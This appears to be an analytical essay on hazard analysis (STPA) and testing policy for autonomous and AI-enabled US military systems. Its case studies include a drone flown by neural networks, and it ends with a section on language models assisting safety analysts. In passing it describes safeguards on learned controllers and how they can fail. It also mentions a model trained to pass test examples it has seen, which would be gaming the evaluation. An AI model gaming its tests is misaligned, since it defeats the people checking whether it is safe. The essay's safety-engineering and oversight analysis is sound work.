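Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If only a procedure or a software setting keeps the operator in that role, a commander may be able to remove that safeguard with an order, without any change to the hardware.

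In a possible loss scenario, jamming cuts the link to the operator, and the commander believes the original approval covers every mode of the weapon. The constraint would require a new review before any mode change and a software lock that the unit cannot open on its own.

### What the testing guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends STPA for finding gaps in requirements, unclear handovers between people and machines, and hazards that arise when no component has failed. For analysing teams, it refers readers to the theses by Kip Johnson and Kopeikin. Its evidence is one flight-test project, in which STPA led to 49 changes to the test procedures.

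The guidebook also lists two limitations of STPA: the quality of its results can vary widely with the analysts' knowledge of the method and the participation of system experts, and it does not directly produce the probability or severity of a risk. Because the guidebook is not a directive and does not cover organisational responsibilities, a programme office can ignore its section on STPA without breaking a rule.

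The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) includes a taxonomy for AI hazard analysis, illustrated with failures of self-driving cars, but leaves more detailed discussion of risk management and safety engineering to later releases. Its main warning is that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid configuration changes make it even harder to generalise from a particular test. This strengthens the case for hazard analysis, which can help testers choose the conditions they most need to test.

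Binding duties appear in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, the stage in which testers try a system under realistic conditions of use. Its requirements include these:

- The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications.
- The programme manager must also set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding.
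- Test organisations must reserve independent test data that developers have not seen.
- Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, and which tests must follow.
- Testers must support the monitoring of fielded systems, including ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

The independent data keep the programme office's feedback reliable, because a contractor that has seen the test examples can train a model to pass them. But the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It therefore does not cover the type of network used in Have Leash or the type of language model used in Maven. The Department plans to extend the manual to the excluded methods when test procedures for them mature.

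The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews exceptions to the manual for systems on the office's oversight list. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The smaller staff can examine fewer test plans and exceptions, though the cut does not make any particular weapon unsafe.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, senior officials must review it before its development and deployment, in addition to the usual tests and reviews (Army Recognition, *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*).

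The directive also covers changes made after initial operational testing. Testers must repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not weakened critical safety features, and they must look for new operating states. Since nobody can list the states inside a neural network, testers need another way to decide how much of the system to retest after retraining.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A spokesperson said in 2019 that the Department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or every weapon that did had received a waiver. These possibilities have very different implications, so a control structure should show waivers as well as completed reviews.

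The policy is under revision. In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, according to Just Security's July article. That period has ended, but no revised directive appeared to be public by early December 2026.

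Just Security also gives an example of an ambiguity that the revision could remove. A drone swarm sets out to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive is unclear on whether the swarm may search for them one by one. In STPA, the attack order could be treated as one that stays in force too long. A constraint could require the permission to attack to expire when the formation breaks up, unless an operator renews it.

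### The risk matrix and one hazard

The Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, comes from the same tradition as STPA. Developers who follow it identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, check that the reduction worked, and ask somebody to accept the risk that remains. As Montes points out, the standard also defines a hazard much as STAMP does.

STPA fits poorly with the standard when developers assess risk. The standard uses a matrix to determine the level of risk from the severity and probability of an accident. The matrix entered the standard in 1977 and has since spread widely. Montes found 41 documents affecting a single Air Force test wing that included or referred to it. An STPA that ends with a list of scenarios and constraints does not provide the risk level that these procedures require.

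The Have Leash hazard in which the wingman comes too close to the lead shows how a team can join the two. A collision could kill a pilot, so the severity is "catastrophic". STPA supplies a loss scenario: glare makes the network misjudge the distance, and the safety filter fails to correct its command. The team then has to estimate how often this would happen. Suppose that:

- the network gives an unsafe command in 1 of every 200 rejoins;
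- the filter fails to correct 1 in 1,000 of those commands;
- 1 in 20 uncorrected commands leads to a collision;
- each aircraft makes 400 rejoins in its lifetime.

These invented figures give a probability of about

0.005 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 400 = 0.0001.

On the standard's example scale, a probability of one in 10,000 over an aircraft's lifetime is "remote", and a catastrophic accident with a remote probability is a "serious" risk.

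Now suppose the STPA control structure shows that the filter and the network use the same camera. Glare would then cause errors in both, and the filter might miss 1 in 5 unsafe commands instead of 1 in 1,000. The probability rises to 0.02, which is "probable", and the risk becomes "high" in the matrix. Under the Department's acquisition policy, a programme executive officer can accept a serious risk, but only the service's acquisition chief, a more senior official, can accept a high one.

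The standard handles software differently, because past failures are poor predictors of whether a particular software function will fail. Developers combine the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has. The resulting index determines how much analysis and testing they must do.

Software that could cause a catastrophe gets the strictest rating whether or not an independent safeguard has time to intervene, so the Have Leash network would get that rating with or without its filter. Developers must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. These tasks don't require anyone to invent a probability, but reading the code reveals little about a neural network, so a programme should also check the training data and experiment on the trained model.

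Software that only informs an operator can get a less demanding rating. Giving a targeting system that rating has the same weakness as Shanahan's framework if the officer cannot detect a wrong recommendation.

### Whether to demand a number

Supporters of numerical risk estimates can point out that managers have to set priorities, because no programme could give equal attention to all 290 of Pennington's scenarios and causal factors for the Loyal Wingman. An estimate also makes assumptions easier to challenge. In the collision example, a reviewer can ask why the team thinks the filter misses only one unsafe command in 1,000. Without an estimate, the team may make the same assumption but record only that the filter is "adequate".

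Montes argues against relying on such calculations because airworthiness is an emergent property, so probabilities for separate parts are not enough to certify it. Multiplying the probabilities for the network and the filter assumed that their failures were independent, but the two shared a camera, and the result was wrong by a factor of 200. The desired estimate can also influence the analysis, because a team that wants a lower-ranking official to accept the risk has a reason to choose the more favourable figure.

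Collecting evidence for the figure may also be impractical. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses no more than 1 in 1,000 unsafe commands, testers would need about 3,000 such commands without a miss. At one unsafe command per 200 rejoins, that would take 600,000 rejoins. Simulation can produce the commands much faster, but the result then depends on how well the simulator reproduces glare. Retraining the network could change which commands reach the filter, so the testers might have to start again.

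The estimates are still useful for deciding what to test first and who should accept the remaining risk. They are a poor reason to remove a constraint, particularly when the probability comes from judgement. A programme office should record the source of each estimate and the version of the model it describes, so that later officials do not apply the estimate to another version.

### Faster approvals and older evidence

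Frequent updates make feedback to higher levels go out of date sooner. A software engineer told Montes that airworthiness certification for a new software capability typically took designers six to eight months and 4,000 hours of work. If a contractor retrained a model every month, six to eight newer versions would exist by the time one version was certified.

Certifying a fixed safety filter could reduce the problem, because the network could then change while its limits stayed the same. The filter would need new tests only if a network update affected its inputs, its assumptions or how often it had to intervene. But the filter cannot enforce constraints missing from its equations, such as the soft constraints in Have Leash.

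Updates can repair faults quickly, but they can also introduce new ones. If every update had an independent 1% chance of adding a dangerous fault, 12 updates a year would give an 11% chance of at least one such fault that year (1 − 0.99¹²). If quick automated tests caught 80% of these faults, the chance would fall to about 2.4%. The upper levels of the control structure therefore need to know how many updates have gone out and how well the tests find faults, as well as whether the latest version passed.

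Flight hours can be a misleading measure of an uncrewed aircraft's maturity, because an aircraft with 2,000 hours may have a well-proven engine but a network that has never flown. The test wing that Montes studied had judged maturity by the number of flights or flight hours, though it had begun to consider sensing and decision-making separately.

American policy has recently put more weight on speed. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on approving weapons and other equipment for use against drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's summary. Under the memorandum, the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must also use interim or conditional approvals when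 testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. STPA supports that principle, since a base without an approved defence may lose people to a drone attack. Reusing another service's tests also makes sense if the system and the conditions are the same.

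The rule depends on who decides whether a change is "material". A contractor may describe retraining as routine maintenance, although it can change every decision the system makes. A safer rule would treat each retrained model as a new configuration until tests show that the earlier review still applies. The memorandum also requires a signed explanation for a refusal, but neither published summary mentions one for an approval. If approvals need no explanation, a busy official has an incentive to approve, and investigators will find it harder to learn why the system was approved. In November, Vincent reported that Hegseth had issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance (*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026).

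The organisations are changing too. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had created a portfolio manager post for unmanned systems that reports directly to the Pentagon's leaders. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, arguing that war was changing faster than the process to support it (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

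The command is still only planned, with a target date of 1 October 2027. Meanwhile, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the portfolio manager will try out a way of buying systems that connects operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Vincent (2026) reported in early December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set internal deadlines.

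Bringing operators and developers together could speed up the feedback that Ding criticises as slow, but the division of work may also make that feedback less independent. The National Law Review associates development testing with the portfolio manager, and operational testing, training and deployment with a joint task force. A task force under pressure to deploy a system may find it hard to report that the system is not ready. A Senate proposal, which Congress had not adopted when the article appeared, would also give a similar command its own operational test authority.

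A possible constraint for this arrangement is that an organisation responsible for deploying a system must not be the only source of evidence that it is safe. A test office outside the command could receive the raw results and repeat a sample of the tests on data that neither the command nor the contractor had seen.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, on software that developers write or test with AI tools. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A similar record for each learned component in a weapon would let the programme office check whether the version it is about to field is the one in the test report.

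## How well the analyses perform

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends STPA on the basis of one case, a drone flown by neural networks in July 2023. Several other military and flight-test projects have tried the method, and some compared it with the technique they would otherwise have used.

### The XQ-58A before its July 2023 flight

The drone was an XQ-58A Valkyrie, a jet in the US military's heaviest drone class. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Ryan Bowers and John Thomas describe the flight as the first test of machine-learning agents on a drone of that class. Bowers worked in the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas, of MIT, helped to develop STPA. The agents, trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, commanded the aircraft's roll rate, throttle and load factor. Separate programmes had developed the aircraft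 and the agents.

The project already had three groups of protections:

- On the aircraft, command limiters cut back any command outside its permitted range, and an automatic cut-off disabled the agent if the aircraft broke a speed or altitude limit.
- The agents had trained to stay within limits, and an agent would disable itself if it exceeded them.
- The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time, and had to do so if the aircraft passed an abort limit. The team also held briefings on how the agent might misbehave.

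The analysts carried out the STPA after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight. The three sessions lasted four, five and two days, and the first two included training. The analysts assumed that the network could do anything at any time, without trying to explain it, and examined whether the protections around it would be adequate. They found four main problems.

The command limiters checked each command separately. If an airframe can withstand 4 g in a straight pull but only 3 g while rolling fast, for example, separate limits on g and roll rate would allow a 4 g pull during a fast roll. The limiters also did not account for earlier commands, so an agent could rock the aircraft more and more widely while keeping every command within its allowed range.

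Testers could not easily change the limits of the automatic cut-off, so they could not set it to the smaller range of speeds and altitudes approved for the test, or try it out without flying to the real limits.

The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed when "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. The abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium* describes scenarios in which confusion over who was flying could have been catastrophic.

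The fourth problem was with a scripted manoeuvre that designers had added to make the handover from the agent to the pilot safe. When control passed, the manoeuvre first levelled the aircraft and steadied its speed, but levelling out could be dangerous if, for example, the crewed chase aircraft were straight ahead.

All of these problems can occur without a part breaking, which may be why they remained after the earlier reviews. According to the Department of Defense, the team found 50 further safety-critical issues in all, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. The changes are better evidence that the analysis was useful than the number of issues is, because analysts can easily add issues to a list, but a test team has to work through every change to its procedures.

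Neither number shows how much of the improvement came from STPA. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows what a second team would have found in 11 days with another method. Experts might have found some of the flaws just by spending more time on the aircraft. One of the two people who reported the results had also helped develop STPA. The count also does not show how many of the 50 issues would have led to an accident.

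Bowers and Thomas are fairly modest about the result, calling the original protections "effective but imperfect" and saying STPA need not be the only method a team uses. They also regret that the analysis came so late. The design was already fixed, so the team had to deal with some flaws through "band-aids" and extra procedures, which Bowers and Thomas consider heavy-handed. Unlike a better limiter, a procedure works only if the pilot remembers it on every flight.

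### The missile defence assessment

An older assessment, of the much larger US Ballistic Missile Defense System, also started late. The system connects radars, ships, command centres and interceptors developed by separate programmes. Each programme had its own safety work, but joining the parts created new risks. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the Missile Defense Agency used a method based on STPA to assess the remaining risk. Pereira was the system's safety officer, and Lee and Howard worked for an engineering company.

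They explain the method with a fictional interceptor system. One of its hazards is that it launches a missile inadvertently. The analysts take each control action in turn and fill in a worksheet for the ways it could go wrong. A "fire enable" command, for instance, makes a launch station ready to accept orders:

- If the command is missing, no launch takes place, so it does not contribute to this hazard.
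- If someone sends it by mistake, the station can proceed towards a launch when other errors follow.
- If it comes too early, there is more time for such errors.
- If it arrives out of order with "fire disable", the station may stay ready when everyone believes it is off.

The unsafe control actions (UCAs) listed at this stage are hypotheses. The analysts next examine the design to see whether each one could happen, and recommend a further safeguard if the existing controls are inadequate. This check matters because a long list may include many UCAs that the design already prevents.

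The example also shows how much the results depend on which losses the analysts choose. In the worksheet, they set aside a missing "fire enable" as a possible concern for the mission. If they had listed a city hit by an enemy missile as a loss, that entry would have been among the most serious on the sheet.

The assessment is evidence that engineers can apply the method to a very large weapon system built by several organisations. A fictional example cannot show how many flaws the engineers found in the real system, or whether another method would have missed those flaws.

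### One flight test, planned twice

Montes made a more direct comparison in his MIT thesis. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School had written a conventional safety plan for a test of an autonomous wingman program. A crewed aircraft with a safety pilot aboard stood in for the wingman. Montes then used STPA to write a second plan for the same test.

| | Conventional plan | STPA-based plan |
|---|---|---|
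| Time | About 10 hours | About 60 hours |
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Causes | 3 | 392 UCAs |
| Safety measures found in this plan only | 1 | 28 of 46 |
| Length | 23 pages | 32 pages |

The row of causes overstates the difference, because one broad cause in a conventional plan may cover dozens of unsafe control actions (UCAs), and Montes says he could have merged some of his. The 28 additional safety measures are more informative, because each is an action for someone to take.

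One of them concerned the altitude gap between the two aircraft. The pilot had to enter it to a tenth of a foot, which similar equipment on other aircraft did not require. A pilot who meant 500.0 feet but forgot the last digit would get 50.0. Montes added a rule that the pilot must read the entry aloud. He also noticed that the lead pilot sent formation commands by pressing a button but got no clear sign that the wingman had received them, so the wingman's crew had to confirm each change by radio.

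Montes missed only one measure, a rule to stay at least 5,000 feet above the ground. He had set altitude limits above sea level, but some routes passed near mountains. At 8,000 feet above sea level, an aircraft is only 1,000 feet above a 7,000-foot peak. Flying too close to terrain was one of the four hazards in his STPA, but he needed the students' knowledge of the routes to write the correct constraint.

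Several things besides the method could explain the difference between the plans. Montes spent six times as long on his plan as the students spent on theirs, and he had read part of theirs, so some of the 18 shared measures may have come from it. He was also a doctoral student of Leveson's, with far more STPA training than most testers. But he knew the aircraft less well than the students did, which makes his 28 additions more impressive.

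Montes also surveyed developmental testing professionals, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions, about how useful the approach would be to them. Their opinions matter for whether test units would adopt it, but don't measure how many hazards it finds.

### Against failure-based methods

Failure-based methods have more trouble with accidents in which every part does its job. Bowers and Thomas give an example based on the X-47B, a drone that can land on aircraft carriers. Its software judges the crosswind from how the aircraft slips sideways at altitude, and so breaks off a landing when too little fuel remains for another attempt. The operator, who has heard that the wind on the ground is acceptable, expects the drone to land and does not force it down. The drone runs out of fuel even though the software and the operator both follow their instructions.

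A fault tree can include any event the analyst thinks of, so it could include this sequence. Pereira and colleagues object that the method doesn't help the analyst think of it, because the tree's contents depend entirely on the analyst's experience. STPA prompts the analyst to ask how the software represents the wind and what the operator believes about it, though it can't guarantee that the analyst will find the answer.

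In *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016) applied STPA to the crew warnings for two subsystems of the US Army's UH-60MU Black Hawk helicopter, the electrical system and the flight controls. They found 126 unsafe control actions (UCAs). They then compared their findings with an independent safety assessment that had used the usual civil and military standards. STPA had found every hazard in that assessment that concerned the two subsystems, and many more causes.

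Rotor-blade de-icing is a good example. If one main generator fails, the de-icing system needs power from an auxiliary generator. The conventional assessment mentioned that wear might prevent the auxiliary generator from starting. STPA found that de-icing could lack power even when the auxiliary generator works, because the crew might acknowledge the generator warning before they need de-icing and then not start the auxiliary generator when ice begins to form.

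The STPA team also disputed some of the assessment's hazard rankings. The assessment had classed loss of external communications as "marginal", but Abrecht and colleagues point out that lost communication contributed to the 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawks. Ranking failures individually can hide how dangerous one becomes in the wrong place or in combination with another.

This study covers more of a real design than Montes's does, but it has a similar weakness. Leveson was one of its six authors, and the STPA team judged for itself which findings matched. The authors also say that a one-to-one comparison is impossible because the two analyses describe hazards at different levels of detail. The claim that STPA found "everything they found, and more" therefore depends on how generously the team matched UCAs with failures.

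Results from a project in the Netherlands were more mixed. *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* (McCafferty and Bumgardner, 2024) describes the analysis of a remotely piloted, roughly one-eighth-scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. The model was a civil research aircraft, although both engineers had ties to the US Air Force. The team examined 33 control actions and found 73 unsafe control actions (UCAs). McCafferty and Bumgardner conclude that STPA probably identifies more risks than the usual test hazard analysis and produces more thorough safety measures.

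They also found it hard to identify specific hardware or software failures with STPA, so they relied on an earlier analysis of component failures for those. Nor could STPA establish whether the designers had chosen the right batteries. The hazard "aircraft performance is limited" led the team to discuss the batteries' spare capacity, but somebody still had to do the electrical calculations.

Some supporters of STPA do not see this as a defect. In a letter in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2023), Ben Luther, who researches how flight testers manage risk, argues that engineers should first make the parts reliable with the older techniques, and then use STPA for problems that arise between working parts. He considers STPA overkill for simpler systems. Another correspondent, Brian Ostermann, makes the similar point that none of the older techniques gives a complete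 picture alone.

That division of labour is sensible, but it makes it harder to test whether STPA is better. Researchers could randomly assign equally trained analysts to teams using STPA, fault trees or failure modes and effects analysis, and give every team the same design and the same number of hours. They would plant known faults of several kinds in the design, and judges would count how many each team found without knowing which method it had used. None of the comparisons above was set up this way. They are good evidence that STPA finds flaws that a finished conventional analysis missed, but much weaker evidence that it finds more for the same effort.

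### Whether two teams would find the same things

The Department of Defense's warning about uneven results applies even to analysts who know STPA well, as Montes's mistake about the mountains shows. But in his comparison, and in the helicopter and Dutch studies, only one person or team carried out the STPA, so these studies cannot show how much the results would change with different people.

There is some indirect evidence on how consistent the analyses are. When staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried CAST, teams of about four or more were the most consistent, though they were explaining past events, not looking for future hazards. Two different teams also found much the same gap in feedback when they analysed aircraft flown by neural networks. The Have Leash team added a signal that shows the crew the state of the network, and the XQ-58A team recommended a clear indication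 of the agent's status for the remote pilot. However, the teams studied different aircraft, and a missing display is one of the easier things to notice in a control structure.

The Dutch study suggests where analysts could diverge. Its team drew the control structure several times, first with too much detail and then with too little. Some of the boxes were not controllers. The team had assumed that a "datalink management unit" made decisions, but the design engineers explained that it only passed data along. A team without those engineers might have spent days analysing unsafe commands that the unit could not issue.

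Even teams that found the same danger could record it differently. If a pilot lowers the landing gear too late, one analyst may enter this under "too late" and another under "not provided", because the gear is not down at touchdown in either case. McCafferty and Bumgardner advise analysts not to worry about the label if it does not change the remedy. A study of agreement between teams should therefore compare the remedies, because comparing the labels would make the teams seem to disagree more than they did.

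Defenders of STPA can reply that variation is easier to correct when reviewers can see where a result came from. Each safety measure in an STPA leads back to a UCA, a hazard and a loss, so an outsider can challenge a particular step. Luther makes this argument in his letter. It works well for what the analysis includes, but reviewers who don't already know the system have a harder time noticing a controller that was left out.

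Disagreement can also be useful. Everyone on the Dutch team believed that a roll command did not move the flaps. When the team checked the documentation, the engineer who had programmed the controller acknowledged that the command was in the code but disabled. The discussion exposed an assumption that could have mattered if someone had later restored that line. McCafferty and Bumgardner regard the shared understanding from such discussions as one of the main benefits of STPA, and a count of UCAs does not measure it.

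### When the analysis is finished

Pereira and colleagues say that engineers often ask when a hazard analysis is complete, and that most methods leave the answer to personal experience. They consider the work complete once the analysts have examined every control action. Abrecht and colleagues go a little further, saying that analysts can show they have identified all the possible UCAs if software generates them from the control structure.

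This makes the work easier to manage. The Dutch project had 33 control actions and four types of error to consider for each, so a manager could check that the analysts had considered all 132 boxes in the table. But a full table shows only that they considered everything in their diagram under the headings they used. They could still have missed hazards, for several reasons.

The diagram may leave out a controller, a command or a line of feedback. If it left out a command, the analysts could fill in all 132 boxes without considering that command.

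Each box can also contain many contexts. If the analysts describe the context with ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the aircraft is low on fuel and whether its radio link works, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which makes 132 × 1,024 = 135,168 cases. Software can list all of these cases, but it will not add an important condition that the analysts left out, such as low sun behind another aircraft.

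The search for loss scenarios has even less of a natural stopping point. An unsafe control action may result from a wrong process model, which may result from a late signal, an overloaded computer, a hurried purchase and so on. Analysts stop when they think they have enough detail to design a remedy. Abrecht and colleagues accept that this step needs human judgement.

Teams also narrow the search on purpose. The Dutch team removed UCAs that could occur only after another error, because it wanted remedies aimed at one controller at a time. That saved work, but accidents often involve several errors in a row. One UCA in the published tables is numbered 89, but the final count is 73, so the team apparently discarded or merged quite a few.

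Luther replies that the worry about missing something comes from thinking in terms of components. An analyst of functions does not need to list every way a sensor can break, because the safety constraint is the same whatever the cause. He is right about broken parts. A constraint that an aircraft must not descend below 5,000 feet without a valid altitude reading covers a dead sensor, a cut wire and a software fault. But the analyst still has to realise that the aircraft needs this constraint, and can leave a function out of a diagram as easily as a part out of a list.

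Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA can reveal, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously discovered only in operation. The XQ-58A findings support this to the extent that the analysis found problems the project had not known about, but they do not show that it found all such problems.

A project could at least estimate how much it had missed by having two teams analyse the same design separately. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals and then seeing how many of a second catch have marks. If the first team finds *a* hazards, the second finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

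N ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*.

As an invented example, suppose one team finds 60 hazards, the other finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the teams have found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different hazards, so about 20 remain. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes *m* too large and the estimate too low, so the number missed is probably higher than 20. Even so, a programme office would learn more from this estimate than from a statement that every box is full.

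### Hours and people

Montes spent 60 hours on his plan: 5 on the control structure, 40 on the unsafe control actions and their causes, and 15 on writing. He thinks a well-prepared team with better software could have finished in about 40 hours, still four times as long as the conventional plan took. The extra 50 hours he spent produced 28 additional safety measures, or about one every 1.8 hours. That seems worthwhile for a flight test if even a few of the measures matter, though a small project may not have an extra week available.

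Group sessions take more staff time. If eight people attended all 11 days of the XQ-58A analysis for eight hours a day, they would have spent 704 hours on it, including training. The number of people is an assumption, but the total explains why Bowers and Thomas list time and the availability of staff among the method's requirements. They recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis, preferably in person, with testers, operators, people who know the design and, if possible, STPA experts.

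Learning the method also takes time. McCafferty and Bumgardner needed about 10 to 15 hours of reading and video tutorials before they felt comfortable applying STPA. They still found their first attempt difficult, but expect later ones to be much faster. Sarah Summers, who teaches STPA to flight testers, concedes in her letter to the Flight Test Safety Committee that people cannot teach it to themselves. These accounts can both be true if 10 to 15 hours is enough to start using STPA but not enough to do it well. In that case, a project that budgets only for the tutorials may get one of the poor analyses that the guidebook warns about.

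Summers responds to the complaint about time by arguing that testers are doing work the designers should have done. If designers used STPA and handed over their control structure, testers would only have to add the parts specific to the test, such as the chase aircraft and the control room. She believes STPA is faster than older methods when designers use it, but admits that its supporters have had less success persuading designers than persuading testers. Until more designers adopt it, the time saving is hypothetical for most test teams.

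Another drawback is that the analyses produce no probabilities, while officials who must accept a risk still expect a rating. Summers suggests ranking remedies by the severity of the hazards they prevent and by how many scenarios each one resolves. This helps a team decide what to do first, but it would favour a remedy for ten far-fetched scenarios over a remedy for one that happens every week, so the team still needs some judgement of likelihood.

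### Language models as assistants

Much of STPA consists of going through a list of prompts and writing down what could go wrong, which language models do quickly. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (February 2025), three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for this. Their example was a harmless chat program that recommends hiking trails.

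The model helped the researchers list 20 groups with a stake in the program and 145 losses that those groups might suffer. It then generated 1,159 hazards, about eight for each loss. Analyzing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With a person supervising, the model merged the hazards into 50. The researchers say they would not have anticipated some of these, such as recommending trails through ecologically sensitive areas. For each hazard, the model also proposed 10 to 15 possible controls, some of them impractical or too expensive.

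The two-dollar fee doesn't include the time needed to check the hazards. If an engineer spent two minutes on each of the 1,159 original hazards, the check would take almost 39 hours, roughly as long as Montes spent finding unsafe control actions by hand. Letting the model merge the hazards first saves most of that time, but it could merge a rare and serious hazard into a vague general one, so the person supervising the merger would have to look for that.

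The final list is also less precise than a trained analyst's would be. One of the 50 hazards is that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", but a missing dashboard is at most a reason why nobody notices a hazard. Wording the hazard as a missing remedy may lead designers to build the dashboard without asking what people need to see on it.

The three researchers present their work as a position paper with an illustration. They did not compare the model's list of hazards with one from experienced analysts, so how many hazards it missed is unknown. GPT-4o is well behind the models available in late 2026, which may do better.

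The researchers defend the model by saying they never meant it to work alone. They see it as a way to bring hazard analysis to developers who would otherwise do none, with people judging which results are relevant and important. The developers of an ordinary phone app may well do no analysis otherwise, but a weapon programme usually has safety engineers already, so the model would have to improve on what they do.

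A trial for military use could start from a finished STPA whose findings experts have confirmed. The organisers would remove one feedback signal from the control structure, such as the one showing a remote pilot who is flying, and ask the model, a team of engineers, and a team using the model to analyse the altered design. Repeating this with many omissions would show how often each notices the missing feedback and how many false alarms it raises. It would also show whether engineers given a long, fluent list by a model stop looking for problems that the list leaves out.
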